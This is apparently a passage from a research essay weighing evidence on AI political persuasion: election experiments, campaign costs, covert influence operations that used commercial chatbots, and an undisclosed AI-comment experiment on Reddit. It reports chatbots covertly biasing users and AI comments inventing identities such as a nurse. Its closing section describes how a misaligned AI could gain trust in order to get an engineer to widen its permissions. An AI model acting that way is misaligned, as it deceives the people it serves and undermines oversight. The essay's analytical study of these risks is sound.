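Opinions on parties and candidates are usually harder to move than opinions on single policies. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a December 2025 *Nature* study in which Hause Lin and colleagues tested, in three countries, whether chatbots could change such opinions. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely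 Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

Before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand, who also worked on this study, told AFP that about one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to Vanguard. He added that people's stated intentions are not the same as their votes. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because most people had firm views of both candidates. Shifts were roughly 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, which voters knew less about, Smithsonian magazine reports.

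Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Being open about the use of AI therefore doesn't prevent it from persuading people. The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, which matches the British results. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts. Rand thinks the models copy a pattern in their training data.

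Lin and colleagues had no human persuaders in their experiments. The claim that the Harris chatbot was about four times as effective as a political advertisement relies on a comparison with advertisements that other researchers tested on different people in 2016 and 2020. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, also point out that voters outside an experiment hear competing messages and can stop reading.

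Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch something unrelated. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault stopped the video from playing, so the researchers had to adjust a figure from an earlier experiment.

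Campaigns actually use short videos, so this comparison is useful for anyone planning a campaign. It is a weaker measure of persuasive skill, because the chatbots had several minutes of a person's attention and the video had at most one minute.

Across two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, Chen and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok the least. They also found evidence against the view that facts explain AI's success. Telling the models to supply information, with the same instruction that had worked best in Britain, gave no overall advantage. It appeared to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with many named sources and numbers did not change attitudes more than others. Attitudes did change more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as signing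 a petition, though the chatbots may have made such suggestions mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

This result is a reason not to tell every model to pile up facts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI is more persuasive than humans because it can say more in the same time, since the chatbots wrote hundreds of words under either instruction. Chen and colleagues also rated how prominent evidence was in each conversation from 1 to 5, which is different from counting claims.

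### Why a review of earlier studies found no advantage

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. It combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, into one estimate and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. AI's advantage was 0.02 on a standardized scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

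The difference is largely due to the studies' dates and formats. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before any of the experiments that compared AI with debaters or canvassers. Five of the 12 comparisons they drew from the seven studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then, and none used a model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. If AI's lead comes from throughput, it should vanish in these seven, because a person with an afternoon to write 200 words on vaccination can include as many facts as the AI does, and the reader doesn't see how long the writing took.

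The meta-analysis can't confirm that explanation. Compared with people, AI did slightly better in conversations than in single messages, but the difference could be due to chance. It became large when Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and topic at the same time, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for such an analysis. The same calculation also made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason not to trust it. Format can't fully explain the results either, because some conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 also failed to beat campaign videos. Later models did beat them, so the models have probably improved as well.

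The average also combines studies with conflicting results. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between them, so 0.02 is a poor guide to how a given model would perform in a given setting. The average gives little reason to doubt the newer experiments, which tested stronger models in conversation against people with proven skill.

For premise 1, then, AI is more persuasive than people in a single text conversation, by about 5 points over the best human persuaders whom AI hasn't coached and by more over ordinary people. In practice the edge could be smaller, because a campaign's staff can paste in prepared answers, whereas the debaters had to type theirs. It could also be larger, because few people would otherwise have talked to a champion debater, and most would have seen an advertisement or nothing. The total persuasion AI adds therefore depends heavily on how many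 people it can get to talk to it, and at what cost.

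## What it costs to reach and move people, with AI and with human persuaders

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to listen. Campaigns have to get people's attention themselves, which often costs more than persuading them. Once estimates include this cost, AI looks much weaker as a tool for parties and propagandists. Persuasion by companies whose chatbots people already use every day remains a concern.

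### The persuasion that a limit leaves in place

A limit on AI would not affect people who persuade for a living. Campaigns buy advertisements, run phone banks, and send canvassers and text messages. Americans received 15 billion political texts in 2022, about 50 for every phone, according to an estimate in Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). Companies hire lobbyists to talk to legislators, and public relations firms to get favourable stories into the news. Some governments pay people to comment online under false names, as Russia did through the Internet Research Agency, which employed hundreds.

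Campaign contact rarely seems to change how people vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments that compared voters whom campaigns had contacted with similar voters whom they had not. Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in US general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded.

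Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers from Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania and Meta removed political advertisements from some people's feeds for six weeks and compared those people with others who still saw the advertisements. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removal had no effect on their political knowledge, polarization, participation or opinion of the candidates, according to a Hungarian news report, Qubit's *A fizetett politikai hirdetésekkel nem lehet hatékonyan szavazótábort bővíteni*.

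The experiment removed both sides' advertisements together, so opposite effects on opinions of the candidates could have cancelled out. Most of the advertisements also targeted the party's own supporters, often to ask for money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a campaign that advertises heavily to its opponents' supporters while the other side does not advertise.

These results suggest that AI will add little if campaigns use it only to produce more advertisements and texts. It may add more through long conversations. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla found that canvassers' conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Such conversations are scarce because they take so much labour, which AI could supply cheaply. Lobbying also differs from advertising and texting, because its audience is a small number of legislators who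 already take meetings.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what it costs to persuade voters with a chatbot and with campaign videos. They treated persuasion as two steps: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance. The price of a persuaded voter depends on both:

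cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who change their mind

Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants measured acceptance. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants for lower university fees for illegal immigrants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the other experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

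The researchers used the 5-point lasting effect for both the video and the chatbot, but assumed the video would have only 1% of that effect in ordinary life, because nobody outside a survey tells viewers to pay attention. They kept the chatbot's full effect but paid to recruit people for conversations, through advertisements on Meta's platforms and through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

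| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The published version gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports the policy five weeks later and otherwise would not have, though that person may not vote differently.

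Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from getting people's attention. In the first Meta campaign, advertising cost about $3.63 per conversation and running the model about $0.05. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen only from $74 to $73. Human persuaders would have cost more, but not prohibitively so. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid untrained persuaders, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages, about as much as the advertising. Using AI instead therefore roughly halves the total cost of such a conversation.

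The evidence that chatbots are cheaper than video is weak. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest answer, 1%, partly because real campaigns have had so little effect in field experiments. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot's effect should probably be discounted too, because people who came through Meta engaged with it less than survey participants did. However, in the later study by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots persuaded people more than a campaign video on the same issue did.

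The 2025 study also concluded that chatbot persuasion is hard to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to persuade an estimated 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer on Meta, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Yet the researchers estimated that the Meta offer would persuade 57,000 voters if half of American adults saw it, compared with 21,000 from a month of video ads on YouTube shown to 42 million people. At the same cost per viewer, the Meta ads would cost about $4 million, which a national campaign could afford. A party might get fewer replies, however, because the test ads came from a university.

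### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, because people already use the chatbot for help with other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use that attention to change people's political views.

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the view the person had held at the start, without revealing that it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

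The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, the shifts would be about 1 and 11 points. Kalla equates them to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

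He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. His design helps support this conclusion. People in a comparable group readily changed their minds after the open conversation, so stubborn participants or an unusually divisive policy can't explain why hidden persuasion did so little.

But the small effect could mean that people resisted the chatbot's arguments or that they rarely saw them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) recommends long studies with many interactions on questions where people hold strong views, because a few interactions are unlikely to change their minds. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more influence, though people might notice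 and stop using it.

Hidden bias in an AI seems to shift people's views when they are already thinking about the issue. Researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere asked 2,500 people to write about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking while consulting an AI they had set to favour one side. People's views moved towards the AI's position, more than when they read similar suggestions as static text, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect.

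A small effect could also matter if the audience is large enough. A change of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would amount to a million people, far more than in any of the campaign projections above, but this calculation is speculative. If Kalla's groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, and a difference of 0.034 standard deviations could well be due to chance.

Kalla's conclusion is therefore reasonable for chatbots that discuss politics only when it comes up. But in the same experiment, he found that openly persuasive conversations had a large effect on the people who had them, so the risk depends on how many people have such conversations.

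### One firm's campaign texts

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots loaded with approved material to answer voters' text messages. A Republican strategist says in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots, had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. In July a partner at the firm had given a higher reply rate of 5–10%, and said that 10–20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. The figures may differ because campaigns text the same person more than once, or because the firm doesn't count every reply as a conversation.

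The average effect on the people who received a text is:

average shift = conversations per person texted × effect of a conversation × share that remains

Both estimates below assume that each text went to a different person, that each conversation was with a different voter, that nobody who ignored the text changed their mind, and that people vote a month later.

The generous estimate counts every conversation and assumes each one has the full effect that AI had in the British policy experiments. It also assumes 40% of that effect remains after a month, roughly as in the earlier British study with GPT-4o. The cautious estimate counts only the 15% of conversations assumed to reach ten texts. It uses the 3.9-point effect that a pro-Harris chatbot had on likely Trump voters, because most campaigns want to change opinions of a candidate. About a third of the effect remained after a month in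 the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

| Step | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations counted | 35,000 | 5,250 |
| Effect of a conversation (points) | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| Share remaining after a month | 40% | 33% |
| Average shift per person texted (points) | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Even the generous estimate is tiny, and it could be too high because people who reply to a campaign may already support it.

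These figures measure points on an opinion scale, not votes. If one in 25 of the 35,000 people changed how they meant to vote, as in the US election experiment, and a third of those changes lasted a month, about 470 people would still intend to vote differently a month later, or one for every 6,400 texts. Some of them would not vote. A few hundred votes can decide a close local race, but the firm's texts presumably covered several races.

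People could also have held these conversations. At 14 minutes each, 35,000 conversations would take about 8,200 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a month. At £12 an hour, their wages would come to £98,000. Untrained people would be less persuasive and harder to recruit quickly. But so few voters reply that AI's ability to hold thousands of conversations a day saves a campaign less than it might seem.

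### Whether attention will stay scarce

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations and may not hold their opinions strongly. Real campaigners first have to stop people from walking away. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

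In an early attempt at AI phone calls, Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio, tried a system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. He says in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that introduced itself as an AI volunteer. Keeping people in a text conversation seems easier than starting one. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier British study could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

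Tadepalli also cites the midterms, writing that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. If AI texting had shifted opinion by 0.06 points, no poll would have detected it.

Capturing attention may also be part of persuasive skill. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts both capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion. On this broad definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. AI might also improve at these skills, for example by writing opening texts that more people answer.

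Others reply that AI already has people's attention and will not have to compete for it. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* describes the hundreds of millions of people who use tools such as ChatGPT every week as a captive audience. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, may hold attention more firmly. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, discusses the attachments people form with these chatbots and the manipulative design users can encounter when they try to leave. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that AI could influence someone's friends, social media and almost everything else they see, so that the person might be unable to avoid its influence.

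Some people also ask chatbots about politics without being prompted. Estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Just before the midterms, the centre had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. Personalized answers leaned slightly towards the user's side. If that slant influences people at all, it is more likely to confirm their opinions than to change them.

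The reply is convincing for a company that controls a popular assistant, because the company could use this attention to reach users without advertising. A government could do the same by putting pressure on the company. An ordinary campaign would still have to get people's attention, and assistants might even make that harder if people let them screen messages as spam filters do now.

It is less convincing about how much influence such attention gives. Participants in Kalla's study used a biased chatbot for eight weeks and barely changed their views. A companion that people trust, and that brings up politics, could have more effect than a general assistant that waits for the user to do so. An agent that chooses which news its user reads could also influence the user's opinions without any conversation.

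### Whether to limit reach or skill

For mass influence, reach matters more than the effect of each message because it has much more room to grow. In the campaign-text example, doubling either would double the total. But if half the people texted had a conversation, instead of 1.2%, the total would rise more than fortyfold. The effect of each conversation is unlikely to grow that much. Even the most persuasive set-up that Hackenburg and colleagues projected would have an effect of only 15.9 points, not far above the 12.9 used here.

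A limit on skill would therefore prevent only a modest part of this harm. Capping AI messages at a debater's length and speed would reduce the generous estimate from 0.06 to about 0.04 points. Rules against unsolicited AI messages could prevent most of such a campaign's influence. Rules against hidden political bias in widely used assistants would help protect the users of those assistants, whom campaigns cannot easily pay to reach.

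Low cost matters most when persuaders have an audience but too few staff to write for it. A propagandist who posts comments under popular news stories doesn't have to win each reader's attention separately, so AI could do the work of a large paid staff. Persuasive skill matters most when the audience is small and already listening, as when a fraudster has a wealthy victim on the phone or an AI system is talking to the engineer who supervises it.

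## Misuse of AI for mass influence

The second premise of the case for limits is that the persuasion AI adds does serious harm. The most familiar version concerns mass influence: people with bad aims will use AI persuasion to move many others, and will do serious harm by it. Four things have to be true for this to happen:

- intent: someone wants to mislead or manipulate the public;
- production: AI lets them make more material, or better material, than they could without it;
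- reach: many people who don't already agree with them see the material;
- effect: it changes what those people think or do, and serious harm follows.

The evidence for intent and production is strong. There is much less for reach, and almost none for effect.

### What propagandists use AI for

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are. Most public evidence of AI's use in these operations comes from AI developers, because they can see what users ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that between February 2024 and October 2025 the company disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules, though that number includes scammers and hackers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that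 in September 2026 Anthropic described three operations run by people working within or for Iranian state propaganda institutions, who used Claude to write content and make it look like independent news.

Influence operations mostly use AI for routine work. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes people probably linked to Iran who generated batches of short comments for X accounts that posed as local residents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked for code to automate logins and for help polishing their work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian operators who told ChatGPT to hide any sign that a Russian had written the text. These uses save labour and help foreigners pass as locals, but they don't require an exceptionally persuasive model.

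AI can save propagandists a lot of labour. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) compared the articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after it began using AI. After it did, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers gave these readers the articles, so the experiment can't show whether the extra output won the site a bigger audience.

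In other operations AI did only a small part of the work. The Russian campaign promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, and used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online. A second Russian front organisation, in Latin America, got most of its original content from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both fronts could probably have operated in much the same way without AI.

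### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. An operation scores 1 if it stays on one platform and nobody outside it takes up the content, 3 if it reaches several communities on several platforms, and 4 if it gets into the mainstream media. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, scored above 2. Some later operations scored higher, including three from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which come first in this table.

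| Operation | What ChatGPT produced | Audience OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles, translations, comments | Single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Long articles, social media posts | About 3,000 followers for the largest Facebook page listed; articles on news websites | Low 4 |
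| Rybar, a pro-Russian network | Posts, translations, batches of comments | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Chinese attacks on US tariffs and technology policy | Short comments, cartoons | Little or no engagement on most posts | 1 |
| The fake Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Few views; related Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

The scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people it persuades. An article on a regional news site can score a 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. Views don't prove influence either. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos from an earlier operation that used an AI newsreader, but saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

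The Rybar posts are close to a natural experiment on what gives propaganda its reach. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The tweets were also worded differently, which may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

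Persuasive writing may help an influence operation more when it wins over someone who already has an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an operation from Iran that placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, under the names of seven invented journalists. According to Moise (2026), in *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*, the operators used ChatGPT to fit articles to each outlet's editorial rules and to write the emails that pitched them. The articles gave the campaign its best chance of reaching a wider audience, while its social media comments drew little interaction. But a pitch to an editor is ordinary business writing, so a model that refused to write one would inconvenience honest freelancers. An editor could instead expose an invented journalist with a video call.

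Refusing to help doesn't necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has likewise seen users move to open-source models after it blocked them, though this was in the context of surveillance. The campaign against Takaichi did badly anyway. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108.

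The same person's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary of one dissident and to have filed thousands of complaints against another, Hui Bo, to make X restrict his account. OpenAI found that X had restricted it but couldn't confirm why. If the complaints caused the restriction, that is more serious than an unread comment, and it didn't require changing public opinion.

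Threat reports could understate the problem, because developers see only the operations they catch on their own models. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model on his own computer appears in none of these reports unless he also uses a commercial model. The reports could also overstate the problem, because developers choose striking cases. Anthropic describes the examples in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in some of what it reports. For example, one of the Chinese campaigns blamed data centres, which OpenAI needs, for higher electricity bills.

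### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, that person can award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there from over 30 accounts without disclosing the use of AI.

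According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model compared them and picked the one to publish after a random delay. In one version of the system, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Another version used GPT-4o retrained on comments that had earned deltas.

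The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and the outcry stopped publication of the researchers' paper, whose draft disappeared from the internet. By Jaidka and Ahmed's own timeline, the experiment had already finished collecting data, though they describe it as halted.

The draft claimed that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. No journal reviewed that figure, and outsiders can't reproduce the comparison between versions, because the public data don't show which model or method produced each comment. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and nobody asked them months later whether they still held their new views. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that AI accounts can argue on a busy forum for four months and that some people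 will say the accounts changed their minds.

The comments themselves are better evidence, since anyone can read them. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them, and checked samples by hand:

- 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research;
- 65% appealed to first-hand experience;
- 43% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a background.

In earlier studies of the same forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human replies in the same threads or test which tactics earned deltas.

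An AI has no first-hand experience of the kind these comments described. If an AI account argues against a vaccine as "a nurse who has seen the injuries", a worried parent gives weight to a witness who doesn't exist. A much weaker model or a person could tell the same lie. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that requiring AI accounts to disclose that they are AI won't be enough. The requirement would still do a lot against this tactic, since an account labelled as AI can't plausibly claim to be a nurse. But propagandists will ignore it, so platforms have to find the automated accounts themselves.

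### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether large amounts of AI-made content would change an election. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements and over $187 million spent on promoting them, up from about $50,000 in 2024. The total may be too low. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the project called an earlier count, published in October, "almost certainly" an underestimate because AI is hard to detect.

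Nearly all of the money spent on the AI-generated advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, won despite one advertisement that showed him plotting inside a Trojan horse and another that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks such advertisements often failed because they were absurd, and that true stories told by real people work better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI advertisements from others.

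The election suggests that making advertisements cheaply on this scale didn't cause a visible swing, although Republicans might have lost by more without them. AI replaced the actors and the film crew, but campaigns still had to pay to show the advertisements to voters.

Foreign networks also seem to have had little influence. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, with minimal apparent effect. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they drew came from their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts in a campaign that also targeted Israel and the coming French elections.

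Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in CNA that some operations may have gone unnoticed and that the people they targeted have a reason to keep quiet. Private messaging apps are especially hard to monitor. A hidden operation big enough to swing the national result would probably have caused a surprise, but many polls had predicted the Democratic victory. An operation that decided a single close race might not have produced a surprising result.

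Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit comments, is more worried about trust. Realistic fakes let people dismiss genuine evidence as invented, and a gradual loss of confidence in institutions wouldn't show up in election results. This loss of trust could do serious harm even if no advertisement changes a vote. But it comes from convincing images and video, so making chatbots less persuasive would do little to prevent it.

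### Swarms of AI personas

The failure of past influence operations may not predict what happens if AI comes to run whole operations. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn about large groups of AI personas that would coordinate with little human supervision. Each persona would keep its own identity and memory, so it could take part in a community for months and adjust to people's reactions. The personas would also vary their wording to avoid looking like copies, whereas older bot networks often gave themselves away by repeating the same text.

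An early form of AI-run mass influence may already exist. In 2025, Anthropic found an operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas, with a structured file that tracked each one's activity and changing views. According to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*, the operation aimed to build lasting relationships rather than go viral.

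The warning combines several dangers, some of which depend mainly on fake numbers and identities rather than on persuasive writing. Suppose a swarm of 5,000 personas comments under news stories about a vaccine, so that readers think most people have turned against it. The false majority would still look like a majority if a mediocre model wrote the comments, but it would disappear if the platform removed 4,999 of the accounts, however well the last one argued. Fake numbers and identities also matter most when a swarm floods a critic with abuse, or fills the web with text so that future AI models will learn from it.

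Skill matters more when personas befriend people and argue with them privately. In the policy experiments, AI was clearly better at this than people, although most of the effect faded within months. Nobody has published a test of a persona that returns to the same person every week and always has an answer ready. Kalla's eight-week experiment found little effect, but its chatbot didn't raise politics itself or pretend to be a friend.

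A swarm could also make up for a weaker model by trial and error. It could post a thousand versions of an argument, measure which ones people share, and keep those. Hackenburg and colleagues made open-weight models more persuasive in a similar way, by having a second model choose among drafts. A limit that made each message less persuasive would therefore be less effective against an operator who can test messages on a large audience.

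### Matching measures to harms

| Harm | What it mainly depends on | Would less persuasive models help? | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False majorities | Number of fake accounts | Little | Account verification, removal of networks |
| Invented witnesses | False identity | Little | Account verification, refusal to invent personal experience |
| Articles by invented journalists | Editors' trust | Little | Checks on authors by publishers |
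| Abuse and false complaints against critics | Number of fake accounts | No | Platform enforcement |
| Fake video of candidates | Realistic images and money for advertising | No | Labels, rules for advertisers |
| Long private conversations with fake friends | Persuasive skill and false identity | Yes | Detection of automated accounts |

A limit on persuasive ability would prevent a large share of the harm only in the last row of the table, and evidence is lacking that this harm is already widespread. In the test's terms, s is small for most mass influence, even if H turns out to be large. A limit that also removed much useful persuasion would be hard to justify on these grounds.

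Account verification could endanger people who need anonymity. If X had to record the legal name behind every account, dissidents harassed by Chinese police would have to trust the company never to leak those names. A platform could instead check that each account belongs to a different real person without recording who that person is. This would make it much harder to run 5,000 personas, though a state that employs hundreds of people could still use their accounts or pay strangers for theirs.

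## Misaligned AI systems that recruit or deceive people

A misaligned AI system would not need to sway an electorate. It might need one engineer to widen its permissions, or one official to disregard a warning. The argument for limits has four steps:

1. A misaligned system may lack the access, legal authority or physical means to do what it is trying to do.
2. People have these things.
3. Persuasion is one way to get people to use them on the system's behalf.
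4. A less persuasive system is therefore less dangerous.

People could help a misaligned AI system knowingly or unknowingly. An engineer might decide that the system deserves more freedom, or she might approve a change she believes is routine.

### How an AI adviser could gain trust

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, doubts that anyone can easily manipulate people in a short conversation if they have no reason to trust the speaker, because evolution would have favoured people who resisted such attempts. But friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do, and an AI has unlimited time for personal contact.

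Barnes described two ways an AI could use that time. A companion could form an emotional bond with someone over months and come to influence their opinions as a charismatic partner would. An assistant could answer questions reliably when the person can check the answers, so that they also trust it when they can't check and let it choose their news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, but called her figures "very made-up numbers". She regarded manipulation as just one tool that an AI capable of such planning might use to gain power.

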